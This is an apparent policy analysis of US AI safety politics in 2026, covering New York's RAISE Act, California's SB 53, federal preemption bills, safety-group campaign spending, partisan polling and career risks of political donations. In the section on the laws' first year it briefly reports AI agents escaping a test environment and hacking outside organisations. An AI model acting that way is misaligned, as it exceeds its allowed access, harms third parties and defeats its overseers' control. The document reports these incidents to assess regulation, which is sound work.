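In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Others saw political pressure. The super PAC Leading the Future had released its first ad against Bores that same week, and an anonymous source told Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, that it had "scared her". The source called this a gut reaction, and Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought Hochul's campaign $250,000, so if money did matter, there was money on both sides.

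The legislature's negotiators won back more than the reporting deadline. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) says that safety plans must describe in detail how a company will "handle" risks, where the governor's version said "approach". The law also creates a state office to oversee AI developers. MultiState notes that the office charges large developers for its costs and can write further reporting rules. A future administration could therefore strengthen the law without another vote in the legislature.

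### Whether New York would have passed a law anyway

Comparing the signed law with California's SB 53 gives a rough measure of what the sponsors achieved. Large developers already had to follow SB 53, so Lapowsky called a New York copy of it "largely redundant", except that New York could punish violations too. By that measure, the sponsors and their leaders gained faster reports, a lower threshold for reporting, somewhat fuller plans and a regulator whose role could expand. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, though these gains are small compared with the ban on unsafe releases that the sponsors lost.

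New York might well have copied SB 53 eventually without Bores. Illinois adopted a similar framework, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest state bills matching what companies already did had become law while stricter ones had failed. Even a modest bill needs a legislator to write and defend it, but several states had one willing to try. It seems less likely that another sponsor would have refused the governor's first offer so close to the deadline.

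An AI bill can fail even when a legislator champions it, as happened in Utah. Doug Fiefia's transparency bill was much like California's law, and a state House committee approved it unanimously. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in the coming session, whereas a state without a champion may have no one to try again.

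The same question applies to the Manhattan seat, since Micah Lasher holds similar views on AI. If he provides half the benefit that Neyman expected from Bores, the value of electing Bores falls by half, and the cost of lowering existential risk by one basis point doubles from $4.25 million to $8.5 million. If Lasher provides nine-tenths, the cost is $42.5 million. Wiener also beat a fellow Democrat, so the value of his victory needs to be discounted for the same reason. Rutinel's seat could easily have gone to a Republican, so his win changes votes more on most subjects, though not necessarily on AI.

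### Federal law in December 2026

Congress has not yet passed a general frontier AI law or a statute preempting state AI laws. The table lists the main attempts since 2025 to limit state laws, drawing on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | What followed |
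|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | Colorado rewrote its AI law before a court ruled on it |
| March 2026 | A White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
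| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission proposal arguing that federal rules already override conflicting state laws | The agency asked for public comment |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would restrict state rules for frontier developers | Its Democratic author is rewriting it |

The most important bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. In June they had circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk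 transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state frontier laws.

After the election, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override state laws that protect people less but leave stronger ones in place. Her revised bill would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

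Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so even if they are united they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. President Trump opposes regulation that he thinks would slow the United States against China, and to override a veto, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. Bernie Sanders thinks Trump might be persuaded, telling NPR that the president "changes his mind every day" (McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Republicans almost unanimously helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, but voting for a federal regulator would be much harder for them.

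Wiener wants to join a select committee on AI if House Democrats create one. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out creating it. Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it because it would take work from their committees. Without a select committee, a newcomer would have to bargain with those chairs. A bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has already attracted more than two dozen House members. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions, but a caucus can't send a bill to the floor.

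Wiener's plans have become far more ambitious than his state bills. After winning, he supported a strong federal regulator, mandatory testing and audits, and a way to shut models down, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). By 3 December he was asking Congress to act within its first 100 days. *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants to block recursive self-improvement until strong safeguards exist, "if ever", and to cap the computing power that companies use for research and training. Sanders wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI.

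After a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, members of both parties tried to add limits on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill, with support from both the Republican Speaker and Jeffries. This was the AI measure with the clearest route through Congress that month, and it had little to do with any of these champions. A champion may therefore matter most in the weeks after a shock, when members of Congress are looking for legislative text that is already written.

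### How the state laws are supposed to reduce risk

SB 53 makes a company's published safety plan enforceable. The plan describes how the company will test a model for dangerous abilities and what it will do about the results. A company under pressure to match a rival's release therefore has a legal reason to finish its tests first. But the company writes the plan itself, so it decides how strict its obligations are.

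Incident reports are supposed to alert officials to failures a company might prefer to keep quiet, and to reveal patterns across companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a "continuous feedback loop" of annual updates to the plans, quarterly summaries and incident reports. The loop works only if officials can interpret what they receive and have the power to respond.

Neither California nor New York requires audits, which would check whether a company does what its plan describes. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) says enforcement in California will depend on news reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Tips may be scarce because late amendments narrowed whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

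The fines are also small. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the $30 million maximum in the original RAISE Act would have been about 6%. The fine alone gives a company little reason to delay a profitable model, though it might still obey the law to avoid bad publicity or lawsuits after a disaster.

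Neither law prevents a company from releasing a model that fails its own safety tests, provided the company follows its plan and makes the required disclosures. The revenue threshold also exempts a well-funded developer that has built a powerful model but still has little revenue, although the danger depends on what the model can do.

### What the first year has shown

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so there is less than a year of experience to judge it by. New York's law does not take effect until 2027. There is no evidence yet that either law has prevented a catastrophe, and such evidence would be hard to get even after many years because catastrophes are rare.

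Compliance would also be weak evidence that the law reduces risk. If CSIS is right that the successful laws mirror what leading companies were already doing, a leading company could comply fully without changing anything. The law's effect would show up mainly later, if a company wanted to drop its safety commitments and the law prevented it.

In the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law was meant to gather early warnings, but it did not require a report on one of the clearest so far. Wiener said Governor Newsom should have signed his original bill, SB 1047. Nobody can know whether that bill's audits or shutdown requirement would have stopped this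 attack.

OpenAI afterwards asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. In November, California published its own recommendations, including security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

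### Useful first steps or too weak to matter

These events support the view that a modest law can grow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but that harm may come first if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The report calls it a "critical first step" and says California still needs better evaluation of models, fuller reports of serious incidents and an answer to recursive self-improvement. Several contributors have since changed jobs, including one who went to Anthropic and an adviser who went to OpenAI, but the free-market Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar case for gathering information before imposing technical requirements.

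Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) disagrees. It argues that managing catastrophic risk takes proven abilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 asks companies only to disclose what they intend to do. This side's best evidence that a weak law can do harm comes from New York, where Hochul used the milder text of SB 53, already adopted by a large state, to replace a stronger one. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that SB 53 had been meant as a floor and was becoming a ceiling. A federal law that copied SB 53 and preempted everything stricter would impose that limit on every state. Bores, however, said New York's final compromise had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling".

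People who want to limit development itself object that if nobody knows how to control a sufficiently capable system, audited plans and prompt incident reports would document a failure without preventing it. They would instead cap computing power or ban self-improving AI, to keep companies from building such a system until someone knew how to make it safe. These limits are hard to enforce. A regulator would have to inspect data centres, other countries would need to adopt similar limits, and better methods would let developers do more with the same computing power.

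Much of this disagreement depends on whether a disaster would come with warning. If AI systems cause a series of worsening incidents over several years, reporting laws could help legislators tighten the rules in time, and electing people who understand the reports would be valuable. If AI instead starts improving itself quickly, the dangerous period might be shorter than a legislative session. A donor who expects that has much more reason to care about whether a candidate would vote to stop a project than about the candidate's record on transparency. Wiener's change of emphasis since SB 53 suggests that a legislator who champions AI safety can move towards stricter limits as the evidence changes.

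### Fragmented rules and competition with China

Leading the Future called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic" state laws that would slow progress and "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership". If the leading developer sets the world's standards and holds the military advantage, a slower American industry could itself be dangerous. The objection to fragmentation is also reasonable, because a company can't easily release a model everywhere except New York, so one state's ban could in effect apply nationwide.

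The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure depends on the group's assumptions and covers AI laws of every kind. The group counted 131 that states enacted in 2025. MultiState lists ten of these in New York, and only one is about catastrophic risk from frontier models. The others deal with matters such as chatbots, deepfakes and hiring.

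Matt Schruers, who heads the association, said at a December panel that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His main example was online safety, where some states require companies to verify ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so. This argument applies poorly to frontier laws, since their heaviest duties fall only on very large companies and New York aligned its text with California's.

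The strength of Leading the Future's argument about China also depends on the law. It is weakest against the existing disclosure laws, because publishing a safety plan takes little time away from training a model. The industry's main foreign rivals also gained more from Hochul's changes than from the original bill, which covered smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, partly to reach Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The final law dropped those models. The argument is strongest against the limits that some safety advocates think necessary. Under a national cap on computing power, American companies could lose their lead unless China accepted a similar limit or export controls kept it from catching up.

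### Strong on AI, but about which risks?

A candidate can have an impressive record on AI regulation without having worked on catastrophic risk. Rutinel helped write Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a broad law about discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. A person wrongly refused a job has good reason to want such a law, but it does little to stop someone from using a frontier model to build a biological weapon.

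The Colorado law also did not last. In May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, the state replaced it with a version that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Members of the new Congress could work on many other AI problems. Representative Yvette Clarke wants rules on how companies use personal data. Valerie Foushee, one of the main beneficiaries of Public First's money, promised after her victory to regulate chatbots and demand transparency and technical standards. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom the group also supported, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks, which is closer to what many AI safety donors care about. Before giving, a donor could ask a candidate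 which AI bill they would introduce first and which parts they would refuse to give up to pass it.

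## Whether campaign involvement makes AI safety a partisan cause

Even after their gains in November, Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to pass a frontier AI law, and many more if President Trump vetoes it. Donors who want such a law could make it harder to pass if their spending led Republicans to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. Americans' views of AI became more partisan between 2023 and 2026, but most of that change came before AI safety groups spent much on elections, and majorities in both parties still want more regulation.

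### Backing candidates in both parties

Public First Action tries to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan cause by helping candidates of both parties through its paired super PACs. The Texas Tribune found that by mid-March 2026 the group's Republican super PAC had spent almost $480,000 on Carlos De La Cruz and about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, both House candidates. Its Democratic super PAC had spent close to $150,000 on Colin Allred, a former congressman from Dallas. Public First's network had put nearly five times as much into Texas Republicans as into Texas Democrats.

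It is less clear what the group gained from its spending. De La Cruz's website called for tighter export controls on chips and better security at AI labs, both of which fit the group's agenda. It also supported AI and crypto development. Mealer's positions fit less well. She told the newspaper that she wanted clear, uniform national rules and would work to put Trump's AI framework into law. That framework asks Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens", while Public First lists protecting the states' authority over AI among its priorities.

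A group that insists on helping Republicans may have to accept some who support only part of its programme. They could still provide votes that a federal law needs, but they are unlikely to champion it. Some Republicans are better matches, such as Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has a bill on nuclear-related risks.

### Working mainly with Democrats

Other groups have concluded that one party is more willing to regulate. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic organisation, spent $6.5 million in 2026 on candidates who wanted more AI regulation. After the election it announced a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI, according to Riccardi in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*. Its co-founder Rob Flaherty argues that Trump's opposition to regulation has given Democrats the lead on an issue that began the campaign as a "jump ball". The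 group also thinks more and worse AI incidents are possible in the coming year and wants to be ready to respond.

Eric Neyman's two favourite candidates, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, were Democrats, though he chose them for their records. A donor looking only for legislators who have already written frontier safety laws will mostly find Democrats, because the main laws come from California and New York.

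How well this approach works depends on the goal. Democrats will control the House, so if they stay united they can block a preemption bill without Republican help. They can also keep passing laws in the states they govern. But they can't pass a federal safety law alone, and a law that only one party supports is easier to repeal when the other party wins.

Partisan attacks might even make Republicans more willing to regulate. In the last week of the campaign, Democrats spent $4 million on ads attacking Republican incumbents over AI in four swing House districts (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). A Republican who fears such ads could respond by supporting safeguards. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues after the election that the slogan "beat China" "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to." But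 a Republican in a safe seat has more to fear from a Trump-backed primary challenger, and might respond to the ads by treating AI regulation as a Democratic cause.

### Staying out of elections

People who want safety groups to avoid campaigns hope to keep access to officials of both parties, whoever wins. Campaigning can also cost researchers their reputation for neutral expertise, as described earlier, and polling suggests that the public values this reputation too. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 48% of Americans named independent experts outside government and the industry among the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. A new federal agency came next at 33%, and 21% chose AI companies.

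A safety group can't keep the issue nonpartisan by staying out of campaigns. Democrats did not need any safety group's approval to run their $4 million of ads, and Trump did not need a donor to provoke him into embracing the industry. Staying out protects a group's own relationships, but it does much less to stop politicians from making the cause partisan to win votes.

### How voters learn which side to take

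Few people have time to form their own view on incident reporting or third-party audits. Many adopt the position of politicians they trust, and some reject whatever the other party's politicians support. Political scientists call the signals voters take from politicians party cues. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula have argued that these cues helped to divide Americans over climate change, and that Republican voters became sceptical partly in reaction to the Democratic politicians who championed the cause in the news. If they are right, a prominent champion can reduce support for a cause among the other party's voters without saying anything unreasonable.

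The partisan gap in how important voters consider AI is smaller than the gap for climate. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 66% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates called environment and climate policy very important to their vote, compared with 15% of those who preferred Republicans, a gap of 51 points. For AI, the figures were 54% and 34%, a gap of 20 points.

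Republicans may already be following Trump's lead on AI. He held a summit with technology executives where he argued that AI companies should "self-regulate". A few weeks later, at the start of October, 54% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 39% unfavourably, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). In September they had been almost evenly split. But Republicans had been as favourable in December 2025 as they were in October, so the September figure may have been a brief dip that would have ended anyway.

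People can like AI and still want it regulated. In the same October survey by Navigator, a progressive polling project, 61% of Republicans, 74% of Democrats and 56% of independents wanted more regulation. Only 12% of all respondents wanted less. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, also describes AI as a rare issue on which voters of both parties want regulation.

The comparison with climate also fails because Republican voters hear conflicting messages about AI from their own party. Trump attacks "doomers" and has said that Americans who want to live in "squalor" should not have a data centre. Yet Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who probably wants to run for president again, has distanced himself from Trump's position, and his elected successor, Byron Donalds, came to support state AI rules. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and some other Republicans were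 worried about the spread of data centres and their effect on electricity prices. Doug Fiefia also won his race in Utah even though the White House opposed his AI bill.

Climate policy and AI safety policy also differ in who pays for them. Climate policy can raise the price of fuel, which gives voters a personal reason to listen to its opponents. Frontier safety rules fall directly on a handful of companies, and most voters would never notice a requirement to publish a safety plan. A cap on computing power might be harder to win support for, especially if politicians blamed it for lost jobs or for China taking the lead in AI. Public opinion on climate also took years to divide along party lines, so agreement on AI in 2026 may not last.

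### How much voters care about AI

The risk of polarisation depends partly on salience, meaning how much an issue affects voters' choices, because politicians have little reason to fight over an issue that wins no votes. Poll results in 2026 differed widely on how salient AI was.

An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. By contrast, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from the Democratic data firm Blue Rose Research, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance. AP's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* reports a poll by AP and the research centre NORC whose result fell between these two.

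| Poll | What it measured | Result for AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in the vote | 56% | – |
| Pew Research Center, published in October | Which of 16 issues were "very important" to the vote | 44% | Economy, 84% |
| AP, before the election | What the next Congress should treat as a high priority | About 40% wanted new AI laws | Cost of living, about 80% |
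| Navigator Research, October | Top five issues for the president and Congress | 21% | Inflation and cost of living, 61% |
| Blue Rose Research, published in March | Rank among 39 issues | 29th | – |

The polls that produced high numbers, such as Pew's, let people call any number of issues important without deciding which mattered most. Navigator let respondents choose only five, so anyone who named AI had to leave out another issue. Navigator's question is therefore a better guide to whether AI would outweigh another issue when a voter chooses between candidates, but people who name AI among five priorities for Congress won't necessarily vote based on it.

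The exit poll also combined AI with data centres in one question, so a voter angry about a planned data centre and its effect on electricity bills would answer yes even if they had never thought about frontier models. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), apparently describing the same question, says that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but "not the most crucial issue".

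Timing explains some of the remaining difference between Navigator's results and Blue Rose's ranking. The share of people naming AI in Navigator's surveys rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October, when AI was level with crime and taxes. Blue Rose's ranking dates from before nearly all of that rise. The firm's deck doesn't show the question or sample used for the ranking. Rogelberg's article gives the ranking a sample of more than 6,000, but that figure matches surveys the firm used for other questions.

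*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose of emphasising alarming results. Blue Rose's deck highlights that 69% of people think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and gives less attention to a near-even split between optimists and pessimists about AI's development. ITIF objects most to a test of campaign messages in which one script claimed that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. Blue Rose reported that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. A test that uses a false claim can show that a message works, but not what voters thought before they heard it. The finding still gives Democratic campaigns a reason to make AI a partisan issue, whatever AI safety donors do.

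### Which party voters trust

The results of polls about trust depend even more on the answers people can choose from. When Pew surveyed 3,554 adults in July, 23% agreed with the Republican Party on AI policy, 22% agreed with the Democrats and 51% agreed with neither. No other issue in Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) had such a large share agreeing with neither party, and the next highest was the budget deficit, at 33%.

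Two months later, a New York Times/Siena poll put Republicans ahead on AI 42% to 40%, well within its margin of error, according to World Journal's *紐時民調：選民對處理AI議題信任度 共和黨領先民主黨*. It was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported the same result as rare good news for Republicans. In October, Navigator found Democrats ahead 32% to 23%, with 44% unsure or trusting neither party.

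These polls asked different questions, so they don't show an 11-point swing to Democrats in three weeks. Only 18% of voters in the Times/Siena poll picked neither party, so its question probably pushed people to choose. Navigator gave people an easier way to avoid choosing, and it asked about "Trump and Republicans", which may have put off people who dislike the president more than his party. The polls suggest that many voters would name a party if pressed but don't hold the opinion strongly. Flaherty may be right that Democrats have gained since the start of the campaign, but much of the public remains open to persuasion by either party.

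### Whether donations caused the division

The best evidence comes from a question Pew Research Center has asked repeatedly since 2021. The table, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), shows the share of each party's supporters who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
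| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 (June) | 49% | 56% |

In 2023, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats by 13 points. By June 2026, Democrats were more worried by 7 points, a swing of 20 points. Fourteen of those points had come by the 2025 survey, and Public First began only late that year, so its spending can't explain them. Concern rose among liberal Democrats and fell among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. That pattern fits the theory that voters take cues from their party's leaders, because strong partisans follow those leaders most closely. But the leaders could have taken positions on AI without any involvement from AI safety donors.

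Donations could have contributed to the remaining six points. The usual ads are an unlikely cause, though, because most ads from the AI super PACs in Texas never mentioned AI, and voters can't learn from an ad about immigration to associate AI safety with one party. The Bores campaign was different because it brought national attention to a fight over AI regulation inside a Democratic primary. On the night he lost, Bores described the industry's donors as "the very people funding Donald Trump", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Statements like that could lead Democrats and Republicans to take opposite sides on AI regulation.

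His description was also partly true. Miller and colleagues report that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million this election cycle and that Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, with most of each sum going to Republicans. Leading the Future supports candidates of both parties, but its main donors' other giving links the industry to the Republican Party. If campaign money made AI partisan, these gifts are at least as likely a cause as the safety side's spending, much of which went to Republicans.

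Data centres seem more important than either. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that opposition to building one locally rose from 32% in December 2025 to 58% in September 2026, including 63% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. The parties differ more over politicians who support local data centres. Pew found that 75% of Democratic voters disliked such leaders, compared with 44% of Republican voters.

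*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres preferred Democratic House candidates by 48% to 25%. Opposition still predicted an intention to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey can't show which came first, and some people may have turned against data centres because Democrats did. Most respondents who explained their opposition cited local effects such as water, noise and electricity. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, the worry closest to frontier safety.

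The national mood also makes AI look more partisan than it is. Exit polls suggest that the elections were more a referendum on Trump than on AI, although Aidan Yao, an investment analyst, thought they looked more like the reverse. CBS News (2026) called the vote "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", with most voters unhappy about his tariffs, his immigration enforcement and the military action against Iran. Voters who disliked both Trump and AI would have voted Democratic whichever of the two they were voting on. Most Republicans told exit pollsters that they opposed a data centre in their community, but Republicans still voted predominantly for their own party.

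### The quarrel among people who want regulation

A group that works with only one party still risks taking sides within it, because Democrats disagree among themselves about AI. Public First, for example, supported Representative Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, her progressive challenger. Foushee's role on the House Democrats' AI commission made her a sensible choice for a group that wants to influence legislation, but to progressives it could look like a group funded by an AI company was helping to beat one of their own.

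Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Bernie Sanders, accused the wider AI safety coalition in an interview of spending against people who want to pause AI development. A reader of *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* thought this unfair, but pointed out that Shakir had said in the same interview that he liked Bores. Shakir therefore seems to object to the donors and their approach more than to every candidate they support.

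The same reader suggested that Coefficient Giving, a large foundation, could rebut the charge that it serves the industry by openly funding Bores's campaign, but then worried that its support might turn "AI populists" against him. A candidate who appeals to both groups may do better without open support from the less popular one.

Progressives and AI safety groups also care about different harms. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus, promised after the election to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". In late October, House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses, HR NEWS reported. Many voters who distrust the industry would find these aims easier to support than a rule on incident reporting. AI safety groups gain allies by joining the progressives' campaign but make their cause less attractive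 to the Republicans they need. If they keep helping moderates defeat progressives, they could lose votes on the left for a compromise bill. With 56 Democratic senators, such a bill needs another Republican vote for each progressive who votes against it.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A new Senate vote on preempting state AI laws would be the most informative evidence, but it hasn't happened yet. In July 2025, nearly every Republican senator voted to remove a proposed moratorium on those laws, and a new vote would show whether they still oppose preemption under pressure from Trump. Switching to support it wouldn't prove partisanship if the new bill contained real safeguards. Separate votes on amendments, such as requiring outside audits or testing before release, would be easier to interpret because each senator would be judging one proposal.

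Votes in state legislatures could help separate the effects of donations and of Trump on Republican support for AI safety bills. Researchers could compare Republicans who received help from safety groups with similar Republicans who didn't, and look separately at states where the White House intervened, as it did in Utah. If donations cause a backlash, Republican support should fall most where safety groups campaigned for Democrats. If Trump is the cause, it should fall after he takes a position, regardless of where safety groups spent money.

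Surveys could test the effect of party cues more directly. A pollster could describe the same frontier safety bill to four randomly chosen groups of Republicans, telling one that a Democrat introduced it, another that a Republican did, and a third that AI company employees had funded its supporters. The fourth would hear only what the bill does. If hearing about a Democratic sponsor lowered support but hearing about the funding did not, donors would have more reason to worry about who introduces their bills than about who receives their money. The question would have to name specific duties, such as testing models before release, because people who say they want "more regulation" may be thinking only of data centres or children's chatbots.

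## What a public donation can cost the donor

Giving to a candidate can also hurt the donor's career. Anyone can look up a federal contribution, and White House officials have said they reject some applicants because of past donations. This risk is especially relevant to AI safety donors, because some may want a government job working on AI and most of the candidates who have written frontier safety laws are Democrats.

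### What the record shows

When a donor gives a campaign more than $200 in an election cycle, the campaign must itemise the contributions and report the donor's name, mailing address, employer and occupation, according to the FEC's *Individual contributions*. PACs and parties do the same for anyone who gives them more than $200 in a calendar year. The FEC's *Sale or use of contributor information* (2018) says that reports go online within 48 hours and that nobody may use them to solicit money or for commercial purposes, which wouldn't stop a White House official from looking up an applicant's donations.

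Anyone can search the FEC website for donors by name, employer, occupation or city. Because the records list employers, people can also draw conclusions about a donor's employer from a gift. Bloomberg's reporters, for example, added up what Anthropic employees had given Alex Bores.

Gifts below the threshold can also appear in public records. Many online donations to Democrats pass through ActBlue, a payment platform that is registered as a political committee. ActBlue lists donors in its reports regardless of how much they gave, so a $3 gift may be as easy to find as a $3,000 one.

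### Which jobs the law protects

A president fills about 4,000 posts with political appointees, such as agency heads and senior advisers, and may choose them for loyalty. Most of the other federal jobs, about 2.4 million, are in the civil service, whose staff normally stay on when a new president takes office. The Hindustan Times' *US State Department rejects report of foreign service officers' loyalty to Trump* notes that federal law forbids discrimination against these employees over their political affiliation. The Foreign Service Act of 1980 gives career diplomats similar protection.

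The boundary has become less clear under President Trump. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a guide written for people in AI safety, describes a new class of about 50,000 civil service jobs, called Schedule Policy/Career, that lack the traditional protections against partisan screening.

### Evidence from political appointments

The clearest evidence comes from three officials in the White House personnel office, which screened job applicants. Early in Trump's second term, they said that any donation to his 2024 opponents or political enemies automatically disqualified an applicant, according to the Washington Examiner's *How White House ‘customer service’ office is handpicking Trump’s top hires*. The officials spoke anonymously, but they were describing their own office's policy and had no obvious reason to invent it. They applied the same rule to past work for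 those opponents, with some exceptions. For example, an assistant secretary of homeland security had worked for Vivek Ramaswamy, who ran against Trump for the Republican nomination.

The screening went beyond donations. Bloomberg reported in Fortune (2025) that applicants were also asked who won the 2020 election. Marcus, in *Hundreds of Trump administration applicants are rejected for lack of loyalty*, relays a Wall Street Journal account of one person who was turned down because they had ties to Liz Cheney in 2017, years before she became a leading critic of Trump. The White House replied that any president is entitled to a team that supports his mission.

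The best-known case involving donations is harder to interpret. In 2025 Trump withdrew Jared Isaacman's nomination to run NASA, citing "prior associations", a few days before the Senate was due to vote. MS NOW's *Why the demise of Trump's NASA pick is different* quotes a New York Times report that Trump had told associates he would withdraw it after hearing of Isaacman's gifts to prominent Democrats. But the Times later reported that Trump had known about the gifts before choosing him. Creitz (2025), writing for Fox News, rejected the donation explanation, pointing out that Trump had appointed people from across the political spectrum and had once given to Democrats himself. Trump was also falling out with Elon Musk, a close ally of Isaacman. Trump later renominated Isaacman, and the Senate confirmed him.

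### Evidence from career jobs

Some screening has reached legally protected staff. In January 2025, senior officials questioned career employees at the National Security Council about their votes, political contributions and social media posts, according to *Loyalty tests and MAGA checks* (2025), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The administration sent about 160 of them home during a review. The government also required applicants for civil service jobs to write an essay on how they would carry out Trump's executive orders, which tested agreement with policy but did not ask about donations. The Daily Beast's *Secret Trump Loyalty Test for U.S. Diplomats Revealed* reports that a federal judge halted the essay requirement in September 2026, finding that it probably violated the Constitution.

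The most serious allegation is that a donation to any Democrat would rule career diplomats out of senior posts. The Washington Sun reported this in October 2026, and also reported that State Department officials had asked diplomats seeking those posts how they voted in the last three presidential elections. The Sun had six sources, three of whom had spoken directly to people who were asked, according to The New Republic's *State Department Unveils Plan to Only Promote Trump Supporters*. The department called the idea an "absurd premise". The diplomats' union has since received first-hand accounts of political questioning but could not confirm that anyone's affiliation had affected an assignment, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Trump's political loyalty tests aren't just wrong, they're illegal* (2026).

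Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Demands Investigation Into Reported Political Loyalty Test at State Department* (2026) argues that tying promotions to votes and donations could break two federal laws. No court has ruled on the allegations.

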